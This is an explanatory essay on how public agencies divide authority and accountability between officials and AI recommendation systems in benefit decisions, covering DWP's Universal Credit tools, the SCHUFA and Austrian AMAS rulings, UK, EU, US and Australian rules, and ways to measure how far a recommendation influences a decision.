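# Dividing authority and accountability between public servants and AI recommendation systems

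## How an agency decides about a person, and where AI enters

Public agencies make very large numbers of decisions about individual people, such as whether someone qualifies for a benefit, how much to pay, and whether to take money back. The public servant who handles the case, called the official here, is normally responsible for the decision. Many officials now use AI recommendation systems, software that produces a score, ranking, summary, draft or proposed outcome about a person's case. A recommendation proposes an outcome or action and takes effect only if an official adopts it, whereas a decision changes the person's legal position or otherwise significantly affects them.

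Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people who are out of work or on a low income, shows how an agency divides the work. The Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) runs it using several kinds of software.

### A claim for benefit

A person who has lost a job applies online for Universal Credit. DWP staff check the claim and, if something is missing, contact the claimant in the first few weeks, by phone or through an online message journal. After the check, the claimant gets a case manager, according to DWP's *Manage your Universal Credit claim after you apply*.

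Claimants who need money before their first payment can ask for an advance. A statistical model scores these requests for fraud risk, and a DWP employee reviews the high-risk ones and approves or declines them. DWP's public record of the tool, *Universal Credit Advances Model*, treats entitlement to the benefit as a separate question, so a declined advance does not automatically end the claim.

Legislation sets the criteria for entitlement and the method of calculation. Officials must establish the facts, such as earnings, savings, rent and who lives in the household. DWP then pays or refuses. A refusal is an adverse decision, a term that also covers cutting, stopping or reclaiming a benefit and imposing a penalty. The housing charity Shelter explains in *Ways to challenge a universal credit decision* that the decision letter must mention the right of appeal, the time limits and the right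 to ask for written reasons. Those reasons must be personal to the claimant. DWP's staff guidance, *Mandatory Reconsiderations*, requires the official to state which evidence counted and why, and how the law applied to it.

A claimant who disagrees usually has one month to ask for a mandatory reconsideration, in which a DWP official called a decision maker looks at the case afresh. DWP expects this to be a different person from the first, though the law does not require it. The award can go up, go down or stay the same. The claimant can appeal to the First-tier Tribunal, which is independent of DWP, only after this step, as the Child Poverty Action Group (CPAG) explains in *Challenging a decision*. Before the tribunal hears the appeal, a decision maker considers the claim for a third time. If the claimant now gets everything the appeal asked for, the appeal lapses.

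### A review for fraud or error

The second kind of case starts with the agency. The person already receives Universal Credit, and DWP picks the claim for checking. This step, selection, is the choice of which people or claims officials will review or investigate. DWP selects some people at random to produce its national statistics on payment accuracy, as it tells claimants in *Appointment to check your benefit payment*. Other selection targets claims that seem more likely to be wrong.

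Targeted Case Review is the largest programme for reviewing existing claims. It began in February 2022 with seven agents and had 3,100 DWP staff by April 2024, according to *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* (2025) by the National Audit Office, which audits public spending for Parliament.

For the claimant, the review begins when a claim review agent sends a journal message asking for proof of identity and bank statements, and arranges a phone appointment. DWP keeps paying during the review unless the claimant fails to send the documents, misses the appointment or turns out to be ineligible. The agent may find that DWP pays too much, too little or the right amount, according to DWP's *If your Universal Credit is reviewed*. CPAG's *DWP's Targeted Case Review* says that DWP recovers overpayments and seeks a penalty or prosecution where it thinks that appropriate.

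Between August 2022 and March 2025 the programme covered 1.15 million claims. In 2024-25 agents found that 20% of the claims they reviewed were incorrect, so four in five people who went through a review had a correct claim. Being selected burdens a person even when no adverse decision follows.

### What the software hands to the official

Software enters these cases in three main forms, and each gives the official something different to work with.

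**Fixed rules.** Programmers write the condition and the result in advance, for example that an award falls by a certain amount if savings exceed a certain level. The official receives a calculation or an alert, and can trace it back to the rule and the recorded fact behind it. Data matching, which compares two sets of records and flags a mismatch, often works this way. It could help prevent errors like one reported in the National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026). Across the benefits DWP measured in 2025-26, it overpaid an estimated £62 million because it failed to take income from other benefits into account, although its own records show which benefits a claimant receives. A fixed rule is only as reliable as the records it uses, and it helps little where the law requires judgement.

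**Risk scores.** A statistical model compares the case with past cases and produces a number, often a probability. The official may see a percentage, a rank, a coloured flag, or just another case in the queue. In the advances system, officials see only another case. DWP does not show them the score or tell them that the model generated the referral, and it mixes high-risk requests with others from a control group. Agencies can also use scores to offer help. The National Audit Office's *DWP is innovating to improve services for customers and value for taxpayers* describes a model that identifies child maintenance arrangements at risk of breaking down, so that caseworkers can step in earlier. DWP estimates that the model keeps an additional 715 cases a month out of arrears.

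**Language models** generate text, and in casework they mostly summarise files or draft documents. Government Transformation's *DWP casework assistance tool wins civil service competition* describes a tool that can write a final summary of a case, which the caseworker can then edit. Such a tool gives the official an account of the case that includes some facts and leaves out others.

AI is attractive in child welfare because caseworkers struggle to find the main issues in long, dense notes. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, worked with a large Canadian agency that feared it was staying involved with some families for too long. They used a language model to pick out notes relevant to the goals in a family's service plan, and labelled notes by hand to check its results. The tools could help signal progress or a departure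 from the plan, but they failed to detect the case trajectories that call for discretionary judgement and social work training, where practitioners would have wanted support. The study covered one agency and one older open model, Llama 3.1, so it is weak evidence of what newer models would miss. The more lasting finding is the mismatch between what was easy to extract and what the workers needed.

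### How a risk score is made, and what a threshold does

Another DWP tool, simple enough to follow by hand, looks for journal messages that suggest a claimant is at risk of harm. DWP's *Urgent Journal Messages* describes how the software searches each message for certain words and phrases, then multiplies what it finds by weights to calculate the probability that the message is urgent. If the probability is above a chosen threshold, the software flags the message as urgent.

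In an invented example, a message starts at −3, the word "eviction" adds 2 and the phrase "no food" adds 1.5. The logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), is a common way to turn the total z into a probability p. A message with both terms totals 0.5, which gives about 62%. A message with only "eviction" totals −1, which gives about 27%. With the threshold at 50%, the system flags only the first message.

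A machine learning model gets its weights from training. Developers feed in past cases with known outcomes, and the program adjusts its weights until cases with the outcome of interest tend to score high. DWP trained the advances model on the outcomes of earlier advance requests to classify requests as high risk of fraud or not. In its fairness assessment of the model, also called *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), the department counts a referral as correct if the human decision maker went on to refuse payment. The assessment therefore measures the model against an official's conclusion, which can be mistaken. The Guardian's *How the DWP is using AI to check benefit claims for fraud* (2023) depicted the process as a loop in which the results of human reviews go back into the algorithm. In such a loop, officials' past mistakes can go back in along with their correct decisions.

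A score has no effect until someone chooses the level at which a case goes to an official. That level determines how many people face a check. Suppose an agency receives 10,000 requests, of which 200 are fraudulent, and each review takes half an hour. The figures below are invented.

| Threshold | Requests reviewed | Fraudulent requests among them | Legitimate requests among them | Fraudulent requests missed | Staff hours |
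|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 500 | 30 | 470 | 170 | 250 |
| Low | 2,000 | 80 | 1,920 | 120 | 1,000 |

Lowering the threshold sends 50 more fraudulent requests to an official, but it also takes 750 more hours and puts 1,450 more honest people through a check. No statistical technique can determine whether that is a good exchange, because the answer depends on how the agency weighs lost money against delay and intrusion, and on how many staff it has.

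The high threshold in the table does three times as well as chance, since 500 requests picked at random would include about ten fraudulent ones. DWP claims roughly the same advantage for the advances model over a random control group. Even so, most of the people the model flags could be honest. DWP estimates that fraud and error on advances came to between zero and £60 million of the £0.8 billion paid in 2024-25. At most, that is 7.5%, and tripling it still gives less than a quarter. The comparison is rough, because it uses amounts of money instead of numbers of people and includes error as well as fraud, but it shows why "high risk" should not be read as "probably fraudulent".

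### Authority, delegation, discretion and accountability

Authority is the legal power to make the decision. In Britain the law gives most benefit decisions to the Secretary of State, the minister in charge, and officials make them in the minister's name.

Delegation means passing down the power to decide, or some of the work around it, and an agency can do one without the other. By January 2025 the contractor TP had the equivalent of about 2,600 full-time agents carrying out Targeted Case Reviews. But IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* quotes a DWP spokesperson, commenting on a trial of AI for choosing which claims to review, as saying that a member of DWP staff would always take the decision. On that account, the contractor's agents do much of the work on a case and a civil servant decides it. An agency can hand work to software in the same way, though a program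 holds no office and cannot answer for what it produced.

An official has discretion when the law lets them choose between outcomes based on the individual case. The one-month limit for requesting a reconsideration leaves no discretion, but officials can choose to extend it by up to twelve months if that is reasonable and "special circumstances" caused the delay. Legislation does not define the phrase, and DWP tells its staff to read it broadly and take each request on its merits. Judging facts is different from exercising discretion, although two careful people can also reach different conclusions from the same file. For instance, an official has to judge the claimant's intent to decide whether an overpayment counts as fraud or an innocent mistake.

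Accountability is the duty to explain and justify conduct to someone who can question it, judge it and impose consequences. Theories differ over who owes it to whom. In a benefit case, it is owed at least to the claimant, through reasons and appeals, and to Parliament, through the auditor.

### Why agencies adopt these systems

The first reason agencies use AI is the volume of work. DWP pays around 24.3 million people. PublicTechnology's *DWP deploys algorithm for UC journals to detect risk of harm* (2025) reported that Universal Credit claimants send about two million journal messages a month, and that staff had to flag the urgent ones by hand before the urgency tool was introduced. DWP also required every claimant who wanted an advance to attend a face-to-face appointment first, until it introduced the advances model and other data-driven controls.

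Backlogs form when cases arrive faster than staff can handle them. When claims surged during the COVID-19 pandemic, DWP suspended some of its controls to pay people quickly, and overpayments rose. Software that sorts cases could allow an agency to keep some checks without delaying everyone.

DWP's *Fraud and error in the benefit system* (2026) estimates that the department overpaid £9.9 billion in 2025-26, or 3.2% of spending, and underpaid £1.2 billion. The department's own mistakes, known as official error, accounted for £1.1 billion of the overpayments and all of the underpayments. About 24 in every 100 Universal Credit claims were incorrect. The National Audit Office has qualified its opinion on DWP's accounts for 38 years running, which formally records a material level of irregular payments. It attributes part of the problem to the complexity of the benefits, which confuses both claimants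 and officials.

It is unclear how much of this AI can fix. The advances model directly saved less than £5 million in three years, through about 7,000 high-risk requests that staff reviewed and rejected, according to a letter from DWP's most senior official quoted in Civil Service World's *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*. He said the department's wider improvements in control had prevented far greater losses.

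Agencies also want consistency. Two officials may treat the same facts differently, whereas a fixed model always gives the same inputs the same score. It will also repeat the same mistake consistently, which an agency may find harder to notice than disagreement among its staff.

### The central difficulty

DWP describes the human decision as the "ultimate safeguard" in the advances system. It approves some requests automatically, and an official sees those that the model or another control flags. In other designs, the official also reads a summary written by software or starts from its draft of the reasons. The person who takes the decision is legally responsible for it, but the system may have shaped most of what that person sees and concludes about the case.

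## When a recommendation is in effect the decision

A benefit refusal normally goes out in an official's name. Under a formal test, the decision belongs to the person who has the legal power to refuse and signs the refusal, and anything the software did beforehand counts as preparation. A functional test instead locates the decision at the step that determines the outcome, which can be a program's calculation of a score before any official has opened the file.

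The formal test is easy to apply. A claimant can see from the letter who decided and when the time to appeal began, and a court knows whom to question. But an agency can satisfy the test by having someone sign whatever the system proposes. A functional test prevents this, but it makes the legal status of a score depend on how heavily officials rely on it, which the claimant cannot see and the agency may never have measured. *When is a decision automated?* argues that legal definitions of automated decisions are a poor fit for systems that assist officials without replacing them. It proposes a taxonomy to help identify which rights and which sector's laws are at stake.

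In the European Union, a person's legal rights depend partly on whether a recommendation counts as the decision. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, prohibits decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have a legal or similarly significant effect on a person, unless the decision is necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. Where a decision counts as automated, the person can also demand meaningful information about the logic behind it.

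### The SCHUFA judgment

SCHUFA is a private German company that supplies credit scores, which predict, for example, whether a person will repay a loan. A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA for the data it held on her and asked it to delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the inputs and their weights as a trade secret. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

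After the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse rejected OQ's complaint in 2020, OQ went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU Court of Justice whether calculating the score was itself an automated decision. Companies had until then commonly assumed that a human step at the end kept a credit refusal outside Article 22, as Noguera notes in *Introductory Note to Case C-634/21, OQ v. Land Hessen (C.J.E.U.)*.

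The Court of Justice ruled against that assumption in December 2023. Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has a legal or similarly significant effect. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the Court read the word broadly enough to include a calculated probability. The requirement of automated processing was easily met, because the Wiesbaden court's question already described a score produced by software, and such scoring is profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics or behaviour.

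The Court of Justice considered how lenders used the score when it assessed the effect on the applicant. The Wiesbaden court had found that the bank refused the loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The Court of Justice concluded that a score on which the lender "draws strongly" affects the applicant significantly, and that calculating such a score is itself a decision.

The Court treated the scoring itself as the decision. No human took part in the scoring, so the decision was automated even though a bank employee was involved later. The Court therefore did not have to find that the employee had merely rubber-stamped the score.

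The court's main policy reason was that treating the score as a preparatory act would leave a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making the decision, SCHUFA would escape the rules on automated decisions, and OQ could not demand an explanation of the score's logic from SCHUFA, which knew it. She could at most demand one from the bank, which generally would not have the information.

The ruling did not make all credit scoring unlawful. The Court left the Wiesbaden court to check whether a German statute authorised SCHUFA's scoring with adequate safeguards, though it noted that the Wiesbaden court had serious doubts.

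### What "draws strongly" leaves open

The Court set no percentage threshold for reliance and no method for measuring it. It accepted the referring court's phrase "in almost all cases" as fact, and did not consider how many of those applicants the bank would have refused without a score. It also did not have to consider what happened to applicants with good scores. A lender might refuse nearly everyone with a low score but examine all other applications carefully, using the score only as information. The score would then be in effect the decision only for applicants with low scores.

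The strength of the test also varies with the language. The English text has "draws strongly", but the German text, in the language of the case, has *maßgeblich*, which is closer to "decisively". An official can draw strongly on a score and on three other pieces of evidence, but it is harder to say that the score was decisive and that the other evidence also mattered.

It is also uncertain how the judgment applies to public agencies, because the gap in protection arose in a chain of three parties. An agency that builds its own model both knows how the model works and makes the decision, so a claimant can ask a single body for an explanation. That weakens the Court's policy argument for treating the score as a separate decision, although its reading of the word "decision" does not depend on how many organisations take part. The judgment does not bind British courts, because it came after Britain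 left the EU.

### The Austrian employment service

Austria soon had to apply SCHUFA to a public body. Its public employment service, the AMS, had been developing the Labour Market Opportunities Assistance System (AMAS) since 2016. The system calculated the probability that a job seeker would be in work for a certain number of days within a given period. It used ten inputs: age group, gender, a grouping of countries, education, health impairments, care duties, occupational group, previous career, the regional labour market, and how long the AMS had been handling the case. It then sorted people into groups with high, medium and low prospects.

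The AMS planned to give the middle group the most help. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, people in the low group could still use 90 to 95% of support measures but not expensive specialised training. Under AMS guidelines, a counsellor would discuss the result with the job seeker and make the final choice of group. The AMS intended to make the system compulsory for counsellors from 1 January 2021.

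In August 2020 the Austrian data protection authority prohibited the data processing for AMAS unless it had a suitable legal basis by the time the ban took effect. The authority argued that legislation had to authorise the profiling expressly because it produced new information about people. It also considered AMAS an automated decision. It accepted that the guidelines left the final decision to counsellors, but it thought internal instructions were too weak to guarantee this and could not rule out that some counsellors would rely on the profile alone.

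**The first court ruling.** The Federal Administrative Court annulled the ban in December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention, and pointed to the guidelines, the training and the interview. The authority had warned that shorter counselling sessions would lead counsellors to adopt the calculated value routinely. The court held that this concerned whether the AMS supervised its staff properly, not whether the processing was lawful. On this approach, the written division of labour was enough, and nobody had to establish how counsellors behaved.

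The authority appealed to the Supreme Administrative Court, which waited for the SCHUFA judgment. Two weeks after that judgment, the court set the first ruling aside (Verwaltungsgerichtshof, 2023). It held that the AMAS value would itself be an automated decision if it decisively determined which group a person was placed in. The counsellor's final say did not prevent this, because the lender in SCHUFA also had the final say. Training and instructions might show that counsellors did not rely on AMAS exclusively, but the value could still be decisive.

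The Verwaltungsgerichtshof sent the case back without finding that AMAS was decisive. The lower court had not established which other factors counsellors took into account and to what extent, or how they were supposed to use the result. The question mattered to the AMS because the Verwaltungsgerichtshof saw nothing in the employment service statute that would authorise an automated decision, although it accepted that existing law allowed the AMS to process the data for job placement.

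**The ruling of 1 September 2025.** After a fresh look, the Federal Administrative Court again found for the AMS and held that the counsellors really decided. PPC Land describes the features it relied on:

- A personal interview always came before the counsellor's assessment.
- Training told counsellors to consider things the model left out, such as motivation, housing, debt and detailed qualifications.
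- Counsellors could correct the value, and had to do so when their own assessment differed.
- The software could not overwrite a correction.
- Counsellors could read a detailed explanation of each classification, and every regional office had an AMAS representative who could check a doubtful result.
- The AMS monitored corrections so that it could step in if counsellors accepted results routinely.
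- Counsellors had to record a job seeker's disagreement and explain their own reasoning.
- An ombudsman in each office handled complaints.

This inquiry is more demanding than the one in 2020 because it covers the tools and information a counsellor would need in order to disagree. Most of the features, however, concern what counsellors could or had to do. Only the monitoring of corrections would have produced evidence of what they actually did.

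The court filled that gap with an assumption about how counsellors would behave. The authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their discretion. The court answered that there were "no indications" that counsellors would treat AMAS as decisive despite clear guidelines and controls. The AMS had little opportunity to test this. Compulsory use never began, and the AMS had to delete everything connected with the project in autumn 2020, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. With no system running nationwide, the lack of indications is weak evidence that counsellors would have resisted poor advice. Two years of records from work under normal time pressure, with no such indications, would be much stronger evidence.

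The court allowed no ordinary appeal, though an extraordinary one remained possible (Eurofound, *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR*, 2025). The victory had little practical value for the AMS, which had lost almost all of its investment of about €2.5 million and whose head, Johannes Kopf, ruled out reviving the system. Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco examined AMAS before the final ruling in *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (2025) and highlighted risks to data protection, transparency and procedural fairness. A finding that counsellors make the decisions does not remove these risks, because a counsellor using the model can still misjudge a job seeker.

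### The British draft and rules that a human has set

Britain has rewritten its version of Article 22, so that a decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British data protection regulator, interprets the new wording in draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026).

The ICO defines a decision broadly, as a conclusion reached after consideration or analysis that may influence what someone does or engage a person's rights. Many recommendations would meet that definition, including some that an official later rejects. But the special rules apply only if the decision is also significant and lacks meaningful human involvement. The ICO counts approving or refusing a benefit as significant. Its criteria for meaningful involvement include whether the person reviewing the decision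 has authority to change the result and understands the system.

The draft also excludes some automation from what counts as making a decision. If a business chooses in advance which payment cards it takes and software accepts or rejects cards accordingly, the ICO considers that a human made the decision. By contrast, a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour to determine whether they may rent an expensive property is making a decision, because it evaluates the person.

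The exemption makes sense for payment cards, but it is awkward for benefits. Suppose legislation ends entitlement above a fixed level of savings, and software refuses a claim because a bank record shows a higher balance. On the ICO's reasoning, the software may only have applied a rule that humans set. But whoever wrote the rule never saw this claim, and the record may belong to someone else with the same name. The claimant could still ask for a reconsideration and appeal, but might not have the extra safeguards for automated decisions.

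Agencies could also try to stretch the exemption to cover scores. A manager who orders staff to refer every case scoring above 50% has set a rule, but the score itself comes from an evaluation of the person. The lettings example suggests that such a system falls outside the exemption. Whether selecting someone for investigation is a significant decision is a separate question.

It is less clear how the British test handles a chain like the one in SCHUFA. The ICO's examples each concern a single organisation. In one, a manager reviews attendance data before issuing a warning, and the ICO accepts this as meaningful involvement. A British court could look only at the manager's review, or it could follow the EU's approach and examine the flag as a decision in its own right, since the ICO's definition is wide enough.

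### Preparatory tasks and principal bases

The EU's AI Act regulates systems before anyone disputes a particular outcome. It classes systems as high-risk if public authorities use them to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim those benefits. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system that poses no significant risk of harm, including by not "materially influencing" the outcome of decisions. The exemption covers four kinds of task:

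- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents by type;
- improving the result of work that a human has already completed;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a human properly reviews it;
- a task that prepares for an assessment, such as indexing or translating a file.

The exemption never applies if the system profiles people. The Act borrows the GDPR's definition of profiling, so a score that predicts a claimant's reliability from personal data remains high-risk even if the agency regards it as merely preparatory. This closes much the same loophole that worried the Court of Justice in SCHUFA.

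For a language model, the result depends on what it writes. A tool that puts a claimant's documents in date order and finds the page showing the rent is doing preparatory work. If it adds that the claimant's account of her income looks unreliable, it is evaluating her, and the profiling exception probably applies. A change to the same product's instructions could move it from preparatory work to evaluation.

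The Act's exemption depends on what the system is *intended* to do. A supplier that claims it has to document its assessment before putting the product on the market, and therefore before any official has used it on real cases. Officials with heavy workloads may later come to treat a preparatory summary as the whole file, a change inside the agency that the supplier does not see.

American federal agencies follow different wording in Memorandum M-25-21, which the White House Office of Management and Budget issued in 2025. The memorandum designates AI as high-impact when its output serves as "a principal basis" for a decision or action with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on people's rights or safety, including their access to government services and benefits. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so an official's signature does not take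 it out of the category. The agency must then, among other things, test the system before use, assess its impact and continue to monitor it.

The words "a principal basis" allow a decision to have more than one. A disability claim might rest on a doctor's report and an AI assessment of the claimant's work history, and both could qualify. The American test is therefore easier to meet than one that requires the score to be decisive. The memorandum sets no numerical threshold for "principal" either, and the agency classifies its own systems.

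### Whether a decision needs a mental process

These European and American rules were written to stop agencies from claiming that a human made a decision when an automated system had in effect made it. The Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018) raised the opposite problem, because the agency disowned a letter on the ground that no human had thought about its contents.

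Pintarich owed income tax and interest. After he discussed the debt with the tax office, an official entered details into a system for producing template letters and did not check the letter before it went out. In the letter, the tax office agreed to accept a lump sum of about A$839,000, which it described as including interest. Pintarich paid on time. The tax office later pursued him for further interest, which he argued it had already decided to waive.

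The Full Court of the Federal Court rejected his argument by two to one. Justices Moshinsky and Derrington held that a decision ordinarily requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it. The letter expressed a conclusion, but the official had never reached one about waiving the interest, so there was no decision to hold the tax office to.

Justice Kerr dissented. He thought the legal concept of a decision had to change as agencies changed the way they worked, since all or part of a decision could now be made without human mental input. An authorised official had caused a letter to go out that any reader would take as a decision. If the agency could later disown the letter because of what the official had or had not been thinking, people could not rely on official letters.

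The majority's approach has some merit where a typing mistake would otherwise give away public money. But it puts the risk of the mistake on the recipient, who couldn't have known how the letter was produced. Such disputes will arise more often as software writes more of each letter. Taken literally, the mental-process requirement could also mean that a fully automated refusal is not a decision, which would leave the claimant unsure what to appeal against.

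Legislation can avoid that result. Australia's social security law allows the responsible department to arrange for computer programs to make decisions, and treats the programs' outputs as decisions of the department's head. Such a rule makes clear that a decision exists and whose it is, but it does not establish how far a program influenced an official who used it as advice.

### What an agreement rate can prove

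Any functional test requires someone to show that the recommendation influenced the decision, and the easiest figure to get is how often officials agree with the system. If an AI system proposes refusing 200 claims and officials refuse 196 of them, the agreement rate is 98%, which looks like rubber-stamping.

A 98% agreement rate may not mean that the recommendation is in effect the decision. If officials working without the system would have refused 190 of those 196 claims, the advice changed six outcomes. If they would have refused only 120, it changed 76. The agreement rate is the same in both cases. A good system that handles clear cases and a poor one that officials follow blindly can also have the same agreement rate.

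The overall refusal rate can also mislead. The invented figures below extend the second version to 1,000 claims, assuming that the advice only ever moved officials towards its recommendation.

| AI proposal | Claims | Refused with the advice | Refused without it | Outcomes changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 200 | 196 | 120 | 76 |
| Approve | 800 | 20 | 96 | 76 |
| All claims | 1,000 | 216 | 216 | 152 |

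With the system, 76 people lose a benefit they would otherwise have received, and another 76 gain one. The agency refuses 216 claims with or without it, so a manager who compared only the totals would conclude that the system had made no difference.

Agreement rates still have some uses. Frequent overrides show that officials can depart from the advice, which would make it hard to argue that a proposal leads to refusal "in almost all cases". If the agency also knows how often the system is wrong, a high agreement rate can show that officials are missing its mistakes. Suppose independent checks find that 20 of the 200 proposed refusals were mistaken. Since officials departed from only four proposals, they accepted at least 16 of the mistaken ones.

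To measure influence directly, an agency needs to know what officials would have done without the advice. The most reliable way to find out is to have the system assess every claim but show officials its proposal for only a random half. Among the claims that the system would refuse, the agency then compares officials' refusal rates in the two halves. In the example, officials refuse 98% of these claims when they see the proposal. If they refuse 60% without seeing it, the advice adds 38 percentage points, or 76 refusals in every 200 claims. If they refuse 95%, it adds three points, or six refusals.

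With 200 such claims in each half, the 38-point effect would be clear, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 31 to 45 points, but the three-point effect could easily be chance. An agency would need nearly 600 proposed refusals in each half to have an 80% probability of detecting the smaller effect. If the same software also wrote the summary that officials read, hiding its final proposal removes only part of its influence, so officials in the unaided half need the original file.

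Another method is to have officials record a provisional view before they see the recommendation and a final decision afterwards. This shows when officials changed their minds. But it takes longer, and officials may stick to a view because they have written it down, which would make the recommendations look less influential than they normally are.

Case-level evidence of this kind may matter in court. In June 2026 the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026) ruled on a man's request for an explanation of his credit score, which a mail-order company had looked up. The lower court had thought it sufficient that scores were a decisive factor in how such companies treated customers. The Verwaltungsgerichtshof instead required a finding about a concrete decision affecting this man, because the mere possibility that a score had influenced someone was not enough. A randomised comparison cannot supply such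 a finding. In the version where the advice changed 76 of the 196 refusals, each refused claimant could show only about a 39% chance that their refusal was one of the 76.

An official can rely completely on a system's recommendations even when they do not change the outcome. If the official copies every recommendation without opening the file, and a careful colleague would have refused the same people, comparing their decisions would show that the system had almost no effect on outcomes, even though nobody had considered those claims. An agency that wants to show that its officials make the decisions therefore also needs evidence of their work on each case, such as which documents they opened and what they found there that the system had not used.

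## Which stages of a case need a human

An agency can leave the decision on a claim to an official and still automate much of the work before it. Handling a claim involves collecting the claimant's documents, working out what they show, choosing an outcome, and then paying or refusing. Each of these jobs can be done by a person, by software or by both.

### Four functions

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) split a task into gathering information, analysing it, choosing an option and acting on it. A designer can automate each function to a different degree, so software might fetch every record while an official chooses the outcome unaided. The three researchers worked in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, and had systems such as air traffic control in mind.

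The model uses a ten-level scale for the choice itself. At the bottom, the computer gives no help. Higher up, it lists the options, and then it suggests one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion only if a person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person objects within a set time. At the top it acts without human input. An agency could truthfully claim human oversight of refusals at either level 5 or level 6. But if the official is off sick, a refusal at level 5 waits for approval, while one at level 6 goes out when the time limit passes.

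Parasuraman and colleagues argued that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. They wanted designers to consider first how the level of automation affects a person's workload, skills, grasp of the situation and readiness to check the system, and then how reliable the system is and how serious a mistake would be. For example, a caseworker who no longer reads payslips may save an hour a day, but after a year may fail to recognise a forged one.

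Applied to a claim for a benefit such as Universal Credit, the model could lead to the following division.

| Stage | What AI may do | What the official does | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gather information | Fetch earnings records, sort documents, flag what is missing | Asks for evidence the records lack, and talks to the claimant if accounts conflict | A record can be out of date or belong to someone else |
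| Analyse it | Calculate income, compare dates, summarise a long file | Settles disputed facts, and reads the original document behind any fact that would reduce the award | A summary can omit the fact that matters |
| Choose: full award | Approve if the conditions are fixed and the records agree | Checks a random sample afterwards | The claimant gets everything due, and a mistake costs mainly money |
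| Choose: anything less, or a discretionary matter | Set out the rule and the evidence for and against | Decides | The claimant bears the cost of a mistake |
| Act | Pay, send the letter, set a review date | Confirms any stop or recovery before it takes effect | A stopped payment does damage before an appeal can |

The stages are less separate than the table suggests, because an official who chooses an outcome depends on what the software gathered and left out. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees privacy in the EU's own institutions, warns in *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025) against assuming that machines will handle the structured work, people will handle the ambiguous work, and the two will fit together. Officials may trust the output too much or too little, and a badly designed combination can have both the slowness of human work and the inflexibility of a machine.

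### What calls for a person

**Discretion.** Legislatures grant discretion because they expect cases that no rule would fit. For late reconsideration requests, DWP could program a list of accepted reasons, such as a stay in hospital, and let software grant an extension to anyone who proves one. An official would read the other requests rather than let the software refuse them, because the House of Lords held in *British Oxygen v Minister of Technology* (1970) that an authority may adopt a policy on how it uses its discretion but must still listen to a person who has something new to say.

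The Australian government's 2026 bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme would go further by letting computer systems make "evaluative determinations", which include exercising a discretion and forming a state of mind, as iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reports. Ed Santow, a former Human Rights Commissioner, objected that the bill lacked safeguards and would make automated decisions harder to review.

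**Disputed facts and credibility.** Matching addresses can prompt an official to ask whether two people who share a flat live as a couple, but no database can settle it. The official has to hear both people and decide whom to believe.

Errors are harder to catch when the claimant does not know what the agency's records contain and so does not dispute them. To deal with this, New Zealand's Ministry of Social Development shows claimants the information on file at their annual benefit review and asks whether it is correct, according to its *Departmental Disclosure Statement* (2026). If the claimant says it is wrong, a member of staff takes over. This check misses people who misread a mistaken record and confirm it. The ministry catches some of them with a separate rule that staff must look at certain cases where the claimant has declared no changes for three years.

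**An adverse outcome.** An official should be involved in adverse outcomes by default, but not in every case. The best argument for exceptions is that some refusals are plainly right. If a 14-year-old applies for a retirement pension and nobody disputes the date of birth, an official's check adds very little. To refuse a claim without an official, the agency should have to show that the refusal rests on a single fact that the claimant has seen and does not dispute. Few refusals in a means-tested benefit would pass that test, since they usually depend on income, savings and household at once.

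Mistakes in benefit decisions can do harm that is hard to reverse, even if the agency later pays the money it owes. Suppose it stops a claimant's payments for three weeks by mistake and then repays every pound. The accounts show no loss, but in the meantime she has missed her rent and borrowed at high interest. Overpayment can also do lasting harm, because a claimant who receives too much for a year has probably spent it by the time the agency asks for it back.

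A person in hospital may not answer letters, and a rule can allow for that if the agency knows they are there. New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* lets people on certain health-related benefits who are in hospital or residential care wait until the first Monday after they leave before they need to send new medical evidence. Such a rule doesn't help someone with severe depression who has told nobody and has stopped opening the post, but an official who phones before stopping the payment might find out. Sending every vulnerable claimant to an official, however, would put the people least able to wait in the slower queue. An agency can avoid that by paying them automatically and requiring a human only before it reduces or stops their money.

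Human assessors in Australia's aged care system could not act on relevant facts that were missing from the system's data. They visit older people and enter data, and the Integrated Assessment Tool, mandatory since November 2025, then classifies how much funding each person can get. iTnews reports that in many cases people whose health had deteriorated asked for a reassessment and ended up with a lower level of support, and that the assessors could not override the result. A Senate inquiry heard that the department had received 834 requests for internal review. The Senate has since passed a bill requiring such tools to support assessors' professional judgement, but the lower house had not yet passed it when iTnews reported.

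Among the four functions, the department assigned gathering information to people and choosing to software. This is the reverse of the usual worry, which is that AI will do the groundwork. The arrangement wasted what the assessors had learned on the visit.

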